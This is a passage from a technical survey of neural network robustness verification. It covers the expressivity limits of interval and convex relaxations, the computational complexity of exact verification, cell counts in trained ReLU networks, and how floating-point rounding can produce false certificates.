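They illustrate the difficulty with a robust network and the input intervals [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. IBP returns the output interval [−1, 1] for all three, so it can't tell the classes apart. The margin 1 − |x| is simple enough to follow by hand:

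| Input interval | True range of f | IBP range of f |
|---|---|---|
| [−3, −1] | [−2, 0] | [−2, 0] |
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| [1, 3] | [−2, 0] | [−2, 0] |

Neither ReLU switches on the outer intervals, and the bounds there are exact. Both switch on the middle interval. The inputs −1 and 1 give the hidden outputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), and f = 0 for both. Any box that contains these two pairs also contains (0.5, 0.5), which no input produces but which also gives f = 0. The box of hidden outputs that IBP computes for inputs from −0.5 to 0.5 already contains (0.5, 0.5), so IBP can't certify a radius of 0.5 around 0, although the true radius is 1.

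Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network sends several inputs to the same value, some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs has an IBP range that includes the value. In the three-point problem, a margin that is positive at every point less than 1 away from 0, and negative at every point less than 1 away from −2 and 2, must be zero at −1 and 1. Some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore has an IBP range that includes zero, so IBP can't certify that interval even though the margin is positive throughout it.

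### Why the two results agree

The theorem rules out a single network that works for every radius below 1. It allows a different network for each radius. The following construction, which is not from either paper, shows this for a radius r between 0 and 1:

u = ReLU(1 − ReLU((−r − x) / (2 − 2r)))

d = ReLU(1 − ReLU((2 − r − x) / (2 − 2r)))

f = −1 + 2u − 2d

Here u rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from r − 2 to −r, and d rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from r to 2 − r. Both are constant within r of each of the three points, so IBP gives exactly f = 1 around 0 and exactly f = −1 around −2 and 2. Four ReLUs are enough for any r.

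With r = 0.9, IBP certifies the point 0 only for radii below 0.95, although the true radius is 1. A larger r narrows this gap but makes the function steeper, because f must rise from −1 to 1 over a distance of 2 − 2r. The slope is 10 for r = 0.9 and 100 for r = 0.99. The approximation theorem has the same limit because its tolerance must be smaller than the margin, which shrinks to zero at the boundary.

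Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't require radii close to the maximum, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer. The points to be certified lie on a line, spaced 2 apart, with alternating labels. If there are at least ⌈2/a⌉ + 5 points, where ⌈2/a⌉ is 2/a rounded up and a is at most 1, IBP cannot certify all of them at radius a for any such network. For a = 0.5, 9 points are enough.

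Each label change along the line needs a rise or a fall, and the function has to turn at least once between one and the next. In a network with one hidden layer, a unit that switches on to make a turn stays on to one end of the line. Later units can cancel its slope, but interval bound propagation (IBP) adds up the absolute values of the slopes. Once these add up to 2, the output bound for an interval of radius 0.5 around a point with margin 1 reaches zero. Some units can stay on towards the left end and others towards the right, but with nine points, too many are still on at one end for IBP to prove robustness there.

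A second hidden layer removes the problem because it can clip each rise as soon as the rise ends. The same construction, with eight clipped ramps built from 16 ReLUs, then lets IBP certify all nine points at any chosen radius below 1.

### The convex barrier

CROWN, a linear relaxation method, can certify all three points at every radius below 1 with the two-unit network f(x) = 1 − |x|, which IBP cannot do with any network. On the interval from −r to r, the linear upper bounds for the two ReLUs are (x + r)/2 and (r − x)/2. Their sum is r, so f ≥ 1 − r, which is the exact minimum.

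*A convex relaxation barrier to tight robustness verification of neural networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately to a convex region can be more precise than the triangle relaxation. This limit, known as the single-neuron convex barrier, applies to verifying a given network, so a different network that computes the same function might avoid the loss of precision.

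Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) study that question in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. They call a relaxation precise for a network if it gives the network's exact minimum and maximum on every input box. The table covers piecewise-linear functions of one input. "Yes" means that every function of that kind has a ReLU network for which the relaxation is precise.

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
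|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Several units together | yes | yes | yes |

With two inputs, the triangle fails even for functions that are both monotone and convex. Baader and colleagues prove this for the larger of two numbers:

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

On the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x1 − x2 ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line for the ReLU is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. This bounds x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) above by (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at the corner (1, 1), while the true maximum is 1.

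No other finite ReLU network fixes this for every box. The proof uses a point on the diagonal x1 = x2 near which every unit either switches exactly along the diagonal or doesn't switch at all. In a small enough square around that point, a single ReLU can replace the entire network without loosening the triangle bounds. This reduces the network to the formula above, which overshoots however small the square is.

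The failure is surprising because the function is monotone, so two opposite corners of a box already give its exact range.

The theorem rules out exact bounds but still allows very tight ones. The formula's overshoot shrinks in proportion to the square. The triangle relaxation is at least as tight as interval bounds, so the approximation theorem also applies to it. For any δ > 0, some network approximates max to within δ and has triangle bounds within δ of the true range on every box. A linear relaxation can therefore still certify some networks, provided that their margins are large enough to absorb the error.

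### Relaxing several units together

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, ask whether a relaxation with enough multi-neuron constraints could make a verifier complete without any branching. They consider the tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which computes the convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains all the possible values) for the whole layer. Even this can fail. Their example takes inputs x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 and computes

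u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5)

f = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|

where more ReLUs supply the absolute values. If u1 and u2 are both positive, their sum is −2x1 − 1, which is at most 1. Otherwise, at least one of them is zero. In every case f is at least 1. But the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) give the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2), and any convex set that contains both also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where f = 0. The next layer receives only this convex set, so the verifier can't prove any lower bound above 0.

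Mao and colleagues use examples like this to prove that, for any convex input polytope and any error size, some ReLU network has a true minimum that exceeds the bound by at least that much. This result would be weak by itself, because multiplying the last layer's weights by a large number is enough to make the gap large, and it multiplies the margin too. They also prove that the relative error can be arbitrarily large.

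Considering several layers together doesn't remove the limit. A relaxation can be incomplete even if it computes the exact convex hull across any block of consecutive layers that makes up 99 per cent of the network. Mao and colleagues prove this by inserting layers that do nothing between the two halves of a difficult network until no such block covers all the parts that matter. The same argument rules out a general guarantee for any fixed fraction below 100 per cent, so only a relaxation that spans the whole network is complete. The proof is weak evidence about ordinary deep networks, because a practical verifier could delete layers that do nothing. Mao and colleagues call the result a universal convex barrier, extend it to sigmoid and tanh, and have checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

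Mao and colleagues also prove that for every piecewise-linear function and every input polytope, some ReLU network computes the function there and has exact bounds under the best one-layer relaxation. They prove this by clipping the network's output at its true minimum and maximum. They present the result as something single-neuron relaxations can't achieve, but it concerns one fixed input set, while the theorem about max(x1, x2) they compare it with requires exact bounds on every box.

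On one fixed box, even IBP becomes exact after clipping. The check is short and not in the paper. On the square with e = 0.5, the example network has a minimum of 0.2, and

0.2 + ReLU(f − 0.2)

equals f at every point of the square. IBP gives it a lower bound of 0.2, compared with −0.6 for f itself. The catch is that the designer has to know the minimum already, so the clip proves nothing new.

The max function distinguishes single-neuron from multi-neuron relaxations. On the unit square, ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2, because neither input exceeds 1. Adding x2 to both sides gives max(x1, x2) ≤ 1, which is the exact upper bound. The triangle relaxation can't use this inequality, which involves x2, because it relates the ReLU's output only to the ReLU's own input z. For two inputs, the convex hull over x1, x2 and the ReLU's output gives exact bounds on max over every box, which no single-neuron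 relaxation can do with any network.

### What splitting changes

These limits apply to a single pass over the whole input set. For 1 − |x|, cutting the interval from −1 to 1 at zero leaves one active ReLU in each half, and IBP then returns the exact range [0, 1] for both. The example with u1 and u2 needs two splits:

- If the ReLU for u1 is off, then u1 = 0 and u2 lies between 0 and 2. That set is convex, and the bound is exactly 1.
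- If it is on, the convex hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0). The bound rises from 0 to 0.5 but is still too low.
- Splitting this second case on the ReLU for u2 leaves two convex sets, and the bound is 1 on both.

Mao and colleagues prove that if each part of the input set stays a convex polytope after every layer, the best one-layer relaxation gives exact bounds on all the parts. They also prove that branch and bound never needs more parts with this relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation, and give an example where it needs exponentially fewer.

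That comparison assumes the search continues until it can guarantee an exact bound for every part. A robustness verifier can stop earlier, when all the bounds are positive. Each multi-neuron bound also takes much longer to compute, so fewer parts don't guarantee a shorter running time. Mao and colleagues suggest using multi-neuron relaxations inside branch and bound and say that all existing methods use single-neuron ones there. They overlook the cutting planes in α,β-CROWN, which can link several neurons.

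### When a Lipschitz certificate is exact

Leino (2023) proves in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that a Lipschitz certificate can find every robust input, even though it looks cruder than any of these relaxations because it summarises the whole network in one constant K. He calls a certification method complete on a class of functions if every decision boundary in the class belongs to at least one function for which the method certifies all the inputs that are robust at radius ε. This is weaker than completeness for a verifier, which must succeed on whatever network it receives, because here the designer can choose the function.

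With two classes, the designer can use the distance to the decision boundary as the margin, counted as negative on one side. This margin has Lipschitz constant K = 1, and the certificate is exact because the margin's absolute value equals the robust radius at every input. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed this way, called signed distance classifiers. In an ordinary network with K = 1, the margin may grow more slowly than the distance, which makes the certified radius too small.

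Leino's theorem covers all functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, so if inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart, some function classifies every input correctly and has a Lipschitz certificate of radius ε at each one. The argument assumes that the verifier has the function's smallest valid Lipschitz constant.

The result fails for piecewise-linear networks when distances are measured in l2. Leino's example is the margin max(x1, x2), which has K = 1 and a decision boundary with a corner at the origin. The point (0.8, 0.8) is about 1.13 from the boundary, but its certified radius is only 0.8. Around the corner, the points at l2 distance 1 from the boundary form a circular arc, while the points with margin 1 form a sharp corner. A piecewise-linear network can approximate the arc with many short pieces but can't match it exactly.

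The certificate rejects more robust points as the number of inputs grows. Leino considers a corner where d flat pieces meet at right angles, and the cube of side ε just beyond it. The certificate rejects the whole cube, although only the part within ε of the corner is not robust. With ten inputs, that part is 0.25 per cent of the cube.

In an experiment with two inputs, Leino placed points around a right-angled boundary so that every point was robust. Two hidden units were enough to represent the boundary, but networks with 20 still left some points uncertified, and certifying nearly all the points took 200. When a network was too small, training tended to flatten the corner, which made the classifier easier to certify but a worse fit to the data.

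This objection depends on the choice of distance, which the paper doesn't pursue. In l∞, the points at distance ε from a piecewise-linear boundary form a piecewise-linear surface. For the corner above, the absolute value of max(x1, x2) is exactly the l∞ distance to the boundary at every input, so the certificate has no gap. More generally, for two classes and a piecewise-linear boundary, the signed l∞ distance is piecewise linear, and a ReLU network can compute it. Leino's argument for replacing ReLU-like activations with smooth ones therefore applies to l2 certificates, not to the l∞ benchmarks on which researchers usually test bound propagation.

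### Do these limits explain the lost accuracy?

Mirman and colleagues' theorems are too narrow to explain why certified training reaches much lower accuracy than ordinary training, although their paper says they do. The three-point result requires certificates at every distance up to half the gap between the classes, and the other result covers only networks with one hidden layer. Leino notes that the classes in standard image data sets are separated by much more than the radii researchers try to certify. At those radii, the approximation theorem guarantees that some network fits the images and can be certified by IBP. It doesn't guarantee that training will find this network or that it will classify new images well.

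Loose bounds at the final verification step don't explain much of the loss of accuracy either. In Kaulen's benchmark at radius 8/255, branch and bound left about 1 per cent of images undecided, yet the CNN-7 network's certified accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below its standard accuracy. Nearly all of that gap consists of images with actual counterexamples. If the limits of bound propagation reduce accuracy, they do so mainly through their effect on the network during training.

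Baader and colleagues' 2023 paper gives a reason to think expressivity favours tighter relaxations, using convex functions of one input. For a function with ten kinks, one standard construction lets the designer choose whether each ReLU switches on to the left or to the right. The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for all 1,024 combinations, but DeepPoly with a lower slope of 0 does so for only one. More good solutions should therefore be available when training with the triangle relaxation.

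In practice, training with intervals still gives better results, which De Palma attributes to easier optimisation. Ease of optimisation therefore seems to matter more at present than what each relaxation can express. Baader and colleagues suggest that tighter relaxations could still produce better networks if researchers solve the optimisation problem. Mao and colleagues make a similar case for training with multi-neuron relaxations, but leave the algorithms to future work and report no experiment that tests the idea.

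## How does the cost of each method grow?

A single pass of bound propagation takes a modest, predictable amount of computation. Interval bound propagation (IBP) multiplies each weight matrix by two vectors, so it takes about as long as running the network twice. For five fully connected layers of 1,000 units, that is about 10 million multiplications. Backward linear bounds take more computation because each unstable unit needs its own pass through all the earlier layers. If every unit is unstable, the number of multiplications grows with the square of the depth and the cube of the width, reaching about 10 billion for the same network.

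Interval and linear-relaxation verification both run in time polynomial in the size of the network. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for exact verification, and there is good reason to think none exists.

### Why exact verification is hard

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Deciding whether a robustness claim has a counterexample is such a problem, because one run of the network checks any proposed point. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would lead to one for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe none exists. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, credit Katz and others (2017) with the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

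A counterexample is a short proof that a robustness claim is false, but a true claim may have no short proof. A finished branch-and-bound tree or a complete list of cells proves the claim, though either can be exponentially large.

NP-completeness also limits bound propagation, and this limit is more general than the convex barriers of the previous section because it applies to any relaxation. A sound verifier that always finished in polynomial time and proved every true claim would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, every sound polynomial-time verifier must therefore fail to verify some robust networks.

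Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that estimating a ReLU network's maximum over a polytope is hard in the worst case, even if the estimate may be wrong by any fixed factor.

A good value of K for the Lipschitz margin certificate is hard to compute for the same reason. Suppose it is hard to tell whether a network's output is ever positive, and the output is passed through one more ReLU. If the original output is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and K = 0. Otherwise K is greater than 0. An estimate of K that was correct to within a constant factor would distinguish the two cases. The product of the layers' stretching factors is easy to compute, so for any constant factor, there must be networks for which the product overestimates K by more than that factor.

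### Listing cells when there are few inputs

These results allow the number of inputs to grow. Many controllers have fewer than ten inputs, and with so few the number of cells grows more slowly. According to a formula from 1943 that Gaines and Bi use, n hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

cells, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. Twenty lines cut the plane into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 cells. Twenty hyperplanes cut 10-dimensional space into at most 616,666. With 20 or more inputs, all 2^20 = 1,048,576 on/off patterns can occur. For a fixed d, the count grows like n^d.

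Froese and colleagues turn this into a verification algorithm that works through the layers in order:

1. Start with the whole input space as a single region, and write down the first layer's formulas for z.
2. Within each region, the next layer's units switch along hyperplanes. List the cells that these hyperplanes create.
3. Use a linear program to discard each cell that doesn't overlap the region.
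4. For each remaining cell, record its inequalities and the formulas for the following layer, then return to step 2.

Let n be the width of the network and L the number of layers, counting the output layer. Each of the L − 1 hidden layers multiplies the number of cells by at most about n^d, so the final list has at most about n^((L−1)d) cells. Deciding a robustness claim then takes one linear program for each pair of cell and rival class. The total time is n^((L−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the network's description.

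With two inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units divides the input space into at most 500,501 cells, which a computer can list easily. With ten inputs, the same layer can create more than 10^23 cells.

### Can an algorithm avoid the exponent?

An algorithm would scale much better if the number of inputs, d, affected only a multiplier and not the exponent of the problem size, N. With N = 1,000 and d = 10, a running time of 2^d · N² is about a billion steps, while N^d is 10^30. Problems that can be solved in the first way are called fixed-parameter tractable. Whether verification is fixed-parameter tractable was posed as an open problem at a 2025 conference on learning theory. Froese and colleagues prove that it is not, even for networks with a single hidden layer, under a standard assumption of complexity theory.

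Their proof encodes a graph problem in a neural network. Each node of the graph has one of k colours, and the task is to find a clique, a set of nodes in which every two share an edge, with one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and its value selects a node of that colour.

Here is a small case with three colours and six nodes. Number the red nodes 1 and 2, the green nodes 4 and 8, and the blue nodes 13 and 21. No two pairs of these numbers have the same sum. The network adds up six functions:

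- For each colour, one function has a peak of height 1 at each of that colour's node numbers and is zero a short distance away.
- For each pair of colours, one function depends on the sum of the two inputs and has a peak of height 1 wherever that sum belongs to an edge.

For example, an edge between red node 1 and green node 4 puts a peak at x1 + x2 = 5. No other pair of nodes has that sum. Three ReLUs are enough for each peak, and all of them fit in one hidden layer.

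If the graph contains a clique, all six functions equal 1 at the corresponding input, so their sum f is 6. If it doesn't, at every input at least one function is zero, so f never exceeds 5. If we define the margin as 5.5 − f, the network is either robust everywhere, with a margin of at least 0.5, or has a counterexample at the input corresponding to the clique. Froese and colleagues ask whether a network's output is ever positive, and this margin turns their construction into a robustness claim. All the relevant inputs lie in a box, so a verifier that can handle a large enough l∞ ball can also find cliques.

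Trying every combination of nodes takes a number of steps that grows like the number of nodes to the power k. A substantially smaller exponent would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that testing whether certain logical formulas can be true takes time exponential in the number of variables. The network has k inputs, so the same limit applies to verification. For a fixed depth, the exponent must grow in proportion to the input dimension d. This rules out an exponent like √d but not d/2, which would be a considerable improvement in practice.

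Depth has a similar effect. Verification is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited, because one number can encode all k choices as its digits and each hidden layer can extract one digit. Froese and colleagues conclude that listing all the cells is essentially optimal in the worst case.

The worst case is a network designed to be hard to verify, with narrow peaks scattered over a large box. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce such a network, and a small ball around an image may contain very few of these peaks. The theorem therefore rules out a method that is fast on every network with few inputs, but it does not show that the networks people want to verify are hard.

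The requirements of boundary checking can also be hard to test. One way to justify the method is to show that the network never gives two different inputs the same output. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, an earlier algorithm tests this in (d + 1)^d times polynomial time, so d doesn't affect the exponent of the network's size. Froese and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears with two or more hidden layers.

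### Narrow networks and repeated runs

Limiting the width doesn't make verification easy either. Bournez and colleagues study ReLU networks with four inputs, at most four units in each hidden layer, and unlimited depth. They prove that, for a single run of such a network, deciding whether any input in one box has an output in another is still NP-complete. This is consistent with the cell-listing algorithm's running time, whose exponent grows with the depth even when d = 4.

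Their main result concerns networks that run repeatedly, with each output becoming the next input. A verifier may have to analyse such a loop when a neural network controls a machine. Here the question is whether some starting point in one box reaches another box within T steps, and the difficulty depends on how large T can be:

| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| T comparable to the size of the problem | NP-complete |
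| T written in binary, so 20 digits allow a million steps | complete for exponential-time guessing (NEXP) |
| No limit | undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no program can answer every such question correctly, however long it runs.

In the proof, the network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two coordinates store the machine's tape and state as base-4 numbers, using only the digits 1 and 3 for the tape. The gap between these digits lets a continuous function read them. Most points in the starting box don't encode a valid tape and could produce false counterexamples, so a fourth coordinate permanently marks any run that reads an invalid digit.

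A classifier runs once per image, so only the single-run result applies to ordinary robustness certificates. The result for repeated runs applies to control systems, and it explains the appeal of Lyapunov functions like those Hyperlyve checks, which prove stability without following the system step by step. The theorem still applies to the whole problem, because a suitable function may not exist or training may fail to find one.

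### How many cells do trained networks have?

Gaines and Bi trained small networks with hidden layers of 16 units on generated data in three clusters, counted every cell, and averaged the counts over several runs. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the hyperplane formula. They give the maximum number of cells for four such layers and for a single layer with all 64 units.

| Inputs | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers | Limit for 4 layers | One layer of 64 units |
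|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 137 | 541 | 1,141 | 2,128 | 3.5 × 10^8 | 2,081 |
| 3 | 697 | 5,628 | 20,000 | 54,900 | 2.4 × 10^11 | 43,745 |
| 4 | 2,517 | 42,243 | 223,000 | 624,000 | 4.0 × 10^13 | 679,121 |
| 5 | 6,885 | 269,000 | 1.78 million | 5.03 million | 2.2 × 10^15 | 8,303,633 |

The measured counts are below the limit by a factor of more than 100,000 in every row. The limit assumes that all 16 switching surfaces of a layer cross every cell of the layers before it, but in practice most surfaces miss most cells. With two inputs, for instance, the second layer divides each first-layer cell into about four pieces on average, out of a possible 137.

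The four-layer networks have roughly as many cells as a single layer with the same number of units, ranging from 39 per cent fewer to 25 per cent more. The number of cells in these networks therefore depends mainly on the total number of units and the number of inputs, with little sign of the exponential growth with depth that the worst case allows. The networks are small and the data simple, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones. Gaines and Bi also cite earlier work by Hanin and Rolnick, who bounded the expected number of cells over all networks with the same architecture.

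The number of inputs still has a large effect. Going from two to five multiplies the four-layer count by more than 2,000. Gaines and Bi's program solves one linear program per hidden unit to find each cell's neighbours, for a total of about 320 million in the largest network in the table. The largest networks took up to twelve hours on 32 processors.

Networks trained on real data soon exceeded this capacity. Gaines and Bi listed all the cells for the last part of an MNIST network, which had five inputs and three hidden layers of 8 units. They stopped after 8 million cells for both the last part of a CIFAR-10 network, which had ten inputs and 128 hidden units, and a network that predicts Californian house prices from eight measurements. The house-price network has a single hidden layer of 128 units, so the formula gives its total as about 1.5 trillion cells, of which the search had covered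 about 0.0005 per cent.

Hyperlyve's complete lists for control networks with eight inputs are consistent with this figure because they cover only a bounded region, and cells outside it need no computation. A robustness ball is usually smaller still. If u units are unstable, meaning that they switch inside the ball, at most 2^u cells can meet it. Branch and bound that splits on these units also has at most 2^u leaves. With 20 unstable units, this limit is about a million, whatever the size of the rest of the network.

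### Moving between cells

The amount of computation a local search needs depends on how many cells there are and how they connect. Gaines and Bi prove that cells have at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs, and their measurements come close to that limit. For a network with five inputs and four layers of 16 units, the average was 9.8, against a limit of 10.

The average may underestimate the number of neighbours in robustness searches, though, because they start at a data point. In all three networks trained on real data, cells that contained training points tended to have more than 2d neighbours, which Gaines and Bi can't yet fully explain. GeoCert's first cell may therefore add more than the average number of facets to the queue. Jordan and colleagues note that, in the worst case, a cell has one facet for every ReLU in the network.

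The cells are also close together, measured in crossings. Gaines and Bi prove that, regardless of the number of inputs, a path between any two cells needs at most (m + 1)^h crossings, where m is the width and h is the number of hidden layers. For four layers of 16 units, the limit is 83,521, but the largest distances they estimated were about 71 to 82 crossings for two to five inputs.

GeoCert may need a long search even when the path to the decision boundary is short, because it has to prove that no nearer boundary point exists in any other direction. Its running time is polynomial in the number of cells and facets it examines, but that number can be exponential. On the small MNIST networks, GeoCert opened at most about 90 cells per image on average, far fewer than in the worst case.

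### Triangulations and subdivisions

Simplicial-map networks have a different cost, because the designer pays it before anyone uses the network. According to Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues, a Delaunay triangulation of n points in d dimensions takes time proportional to

n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉

where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up. In the plane, the number of triangles is at most about twice the number of points, which matches the 3,596 triangles for 1,797 digit images. In ten dimensions the exponent is 5, so the 60,000 training images of MNIST, reduced to ten numbers each, could require on the order of 10^24 steps. At the full 784 dimensions the exponent is 392. Randomly scattered points usually give far fewer simplices than these worst cases, but the growth with dimension remains steep.

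Barycentric subdivision is much worse. It splits each d-dimensional simplex into (d + 1)! smaller ones, where (d + 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d + 1. The standard bound guarantees only that the longest edge shrinks to at most d/(d + 1) of its previous length. In ten dimensions, one subdivision splits each simplex into almost 40 million pieces but is guaranteed to shorten the longest edge by only about 9 per cent. The table shows what it takes to guarantee simplices ten times smaller.

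| Inputs | Pieces from one subdivision | Subdivisions needed | Pieces per original simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 46,656 |
| 3 | 24 | 9 | 2.6 × 10^12 |
| 5 | 720 | 13 | 1.4 × 10^37 |
| 10 | 39,916,800 | 25 | about 10^190 |

Some simplices shrink faster than the bound guarantees, so fewer subdivisions may be enough. But even a few subdivisions make the network very large, because the first hidden layer has d + 1 units for every simplex. Six subdivisions of the digit triangulation in the plane would require about 500 million units.

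The choice of subdivision causes much of this growth. If every piece kept the shape of the original simplex at a tenth of its edge length, 10^10 pieces would match its volume in ten dimensions, which is 180 orders of magnitude below the barycentric figure. SIMAP's sorting method can limit the computation needed to run such a network, but the designer must also choose the position of every vertex to construct the robust band of Theorem 3.

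### The costs side by side

Boundary checking needs a separate bound for each of the 2d faces of a d-dimensional box, even before any further subdivision. When the network has many inputs, the bounds barely improve, so the method stops being useful before it requires too much computation.

For persistent homology, the dimension that affects cost is that of the space containing the points. An ORBIT5K cloud has 2,000 coordinates, but it consists of 1,000 points in the plane. A program can compute its loops from the Delaunay triangulation, which has fewer than 2,000 triangles. The Rips complex, which uses only the distances between points, can have 166 million. The standard algorithm takes at most cubic time in the number of simplices, so the choice of complex can greatly change the running time.

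In the table, unless otherwise noted, n is the width of the network, L is the number of layers including the output layer, and d is the number of inputs. The last column gives the largest case among the experiments in the earlier sections.

| Method | How the cost grows | Largest case |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | about two runs of the network | certified training on CIFAR-10, 3,072 inputs |
| Backward linear bounds | up to about L²n³ | VGG-16, as part of α,β-CROWN |
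| Branch and bound | up to 2^u bound computations for u unstable units | VGG-16, 150,528 inputs and 138 million parameters |
| Cell search around one input | polynomial in the cells opened, which can be exponentially many | 784 inputs, 70 hidden units |
| Complete list of cells | up to about n^((L−1)d) | 8 inputs, 512 hidden units, 6.4 million cells |
| Delaunay triangulation | n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉ for n points | 5 inputs, about 3,700 points |
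| Barycentric subdivision | ((d + 1)!)^t pieces per simplex after t subdivisions | 5 inputs, 2 subdivisions |
| Boundary faces | 2d bounds, more with cuts | 80 inputs, 160 faces |
| Persistent homology | up to the cube of the number of simplices | 1,000 points in the plane |

The last column shows the largest problems researchers have tried, which aren't always the largest a method can handle. α,β-CROWN has had years of engineering and runs on GPUs, whereas GeoCert's experiments date from 2019. Most units in the VGG-16 problems are stable, so u is far smaller than one would expect from the network's size. The five-input limit for triangulations is firmer, because the computation required grows so quickly with the number of inputs that a faster computer could handle only a few more.

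## Do the proofs hold in computer arithmetic?

The theorems so far concern networks that compute with real numbers. Actual networks and verifiers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits (24 in the common 32-bit format, float32, and 53 in the 64-bit format). After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. A certificate can therefore be false because rounding may introduce an error into the verifier's calculation, or because the verifier may correctly prove a property of the real-number network that the floating-point network lacks.

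### A sum that changes sign

Suppose a network computes a margin as

2^24 + 1 − 2^24 − 0.5

Rounding can change a network's label if the label depends on the sign of a sum such as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 − 0.5. The exact value is 0.5, but float32 arithmetic gives −0.5 when the terms are added from left to right. Float32 numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart, so 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, and the next two steps give 0 and −0.5. Float32 gives 0.5 if the order is 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 − 0.5, and the 64-bit format gives 0.5 in either order. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the first three terms to show that both order and precision matter.

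A verifier can protect its own calculation with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the first order, the bounds on the running total are [2^24, 2^24 + 2], then [0, 2], then [−0.5, 1.5]. The last interval contains both the true value and the float32 result. Its lower bound is negative, so the verifier issues no certificate.

Szász and colleagues prove that intervals computed with outward rounding always contain the real-number result. They may not contain the result on the machine that runs the network, because that machine may add the terms in a different order. In the second order above, every step is exact and the interval is [0.5, 0.5]. A verifier using that order would certify a margin that comes out negative on a machine using the first order. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once.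 If the order is fixed and known, interval bounds computed in that order with the same precision and rounding are sound for that machine.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, DeepPoly and MIPVerify, on networks designed to behave differently under different arithmetic. Every verifier missed some of the differences. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers say it maintains floating-point soundness, but Szász and colleagues did not test it.

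### False certificates

Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding errors because they certify up to the true limit of robustness. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) studied MIPVerify, which relies on a floating-point integer-programming solver. They darkened images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 until MIPVerify could only just certify them, then searched for counterexamples in five implementations of the same networks. They found counterexamples in 82 of 320 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10. The least precise implementation, which used a fast method for convolutions, had counterexamples in 32 of its 64 cases.

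CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds left some margin for rounding errors, but nothing guarantees that the margin is always large enough. For the same reason, Jia and Rinard reject the fix of verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed.

A Lipschitz certificate is usually looser still. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. He found false certificates on all three float32 image networks he tested, but at l2 radii of only about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6. At the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, he searched around the test images and found none.

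When Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, test accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, but 24 of the 9,549 certified images now had counterexamples at the usual radius. On CIFAR-10, 7.9 per cent of the certified images had counterexamples. Rounding therefore seems to be a small problem for these networks as trained, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted source.

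Increasing K can't solve this. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant in the usual sense. Murray keeps the real-number network's K and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball. In a simple version of this argument, each score moves by at most δ. Rounding can then change the margin by 2δ at the given input and by another 2δ at the perturbed one, so the certified radius becomes

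(M − 4δ) / (2K)

With M = 3, K = 5 and δ = 0.001, it falls from 0.3 to 0.2996.

Murray's networks lost little certified accuracy to the rounding allowance, except the CIFAR-10 one, where measuring the rounding errors in advance recovered most of the loss. A loose allowance can cause a much larger loss. GPUPoly, a verifier that also accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing in float32 on four of the five image networks in his comparison. Murray checked his theory in Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program that has not been proved correct in this way.

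### Disagreements in the competitions

When two tools give conflicting results at VNN-COMP, the one that reports a counterexample has to provide it. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that allowing this tolerance changes the problem, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct.

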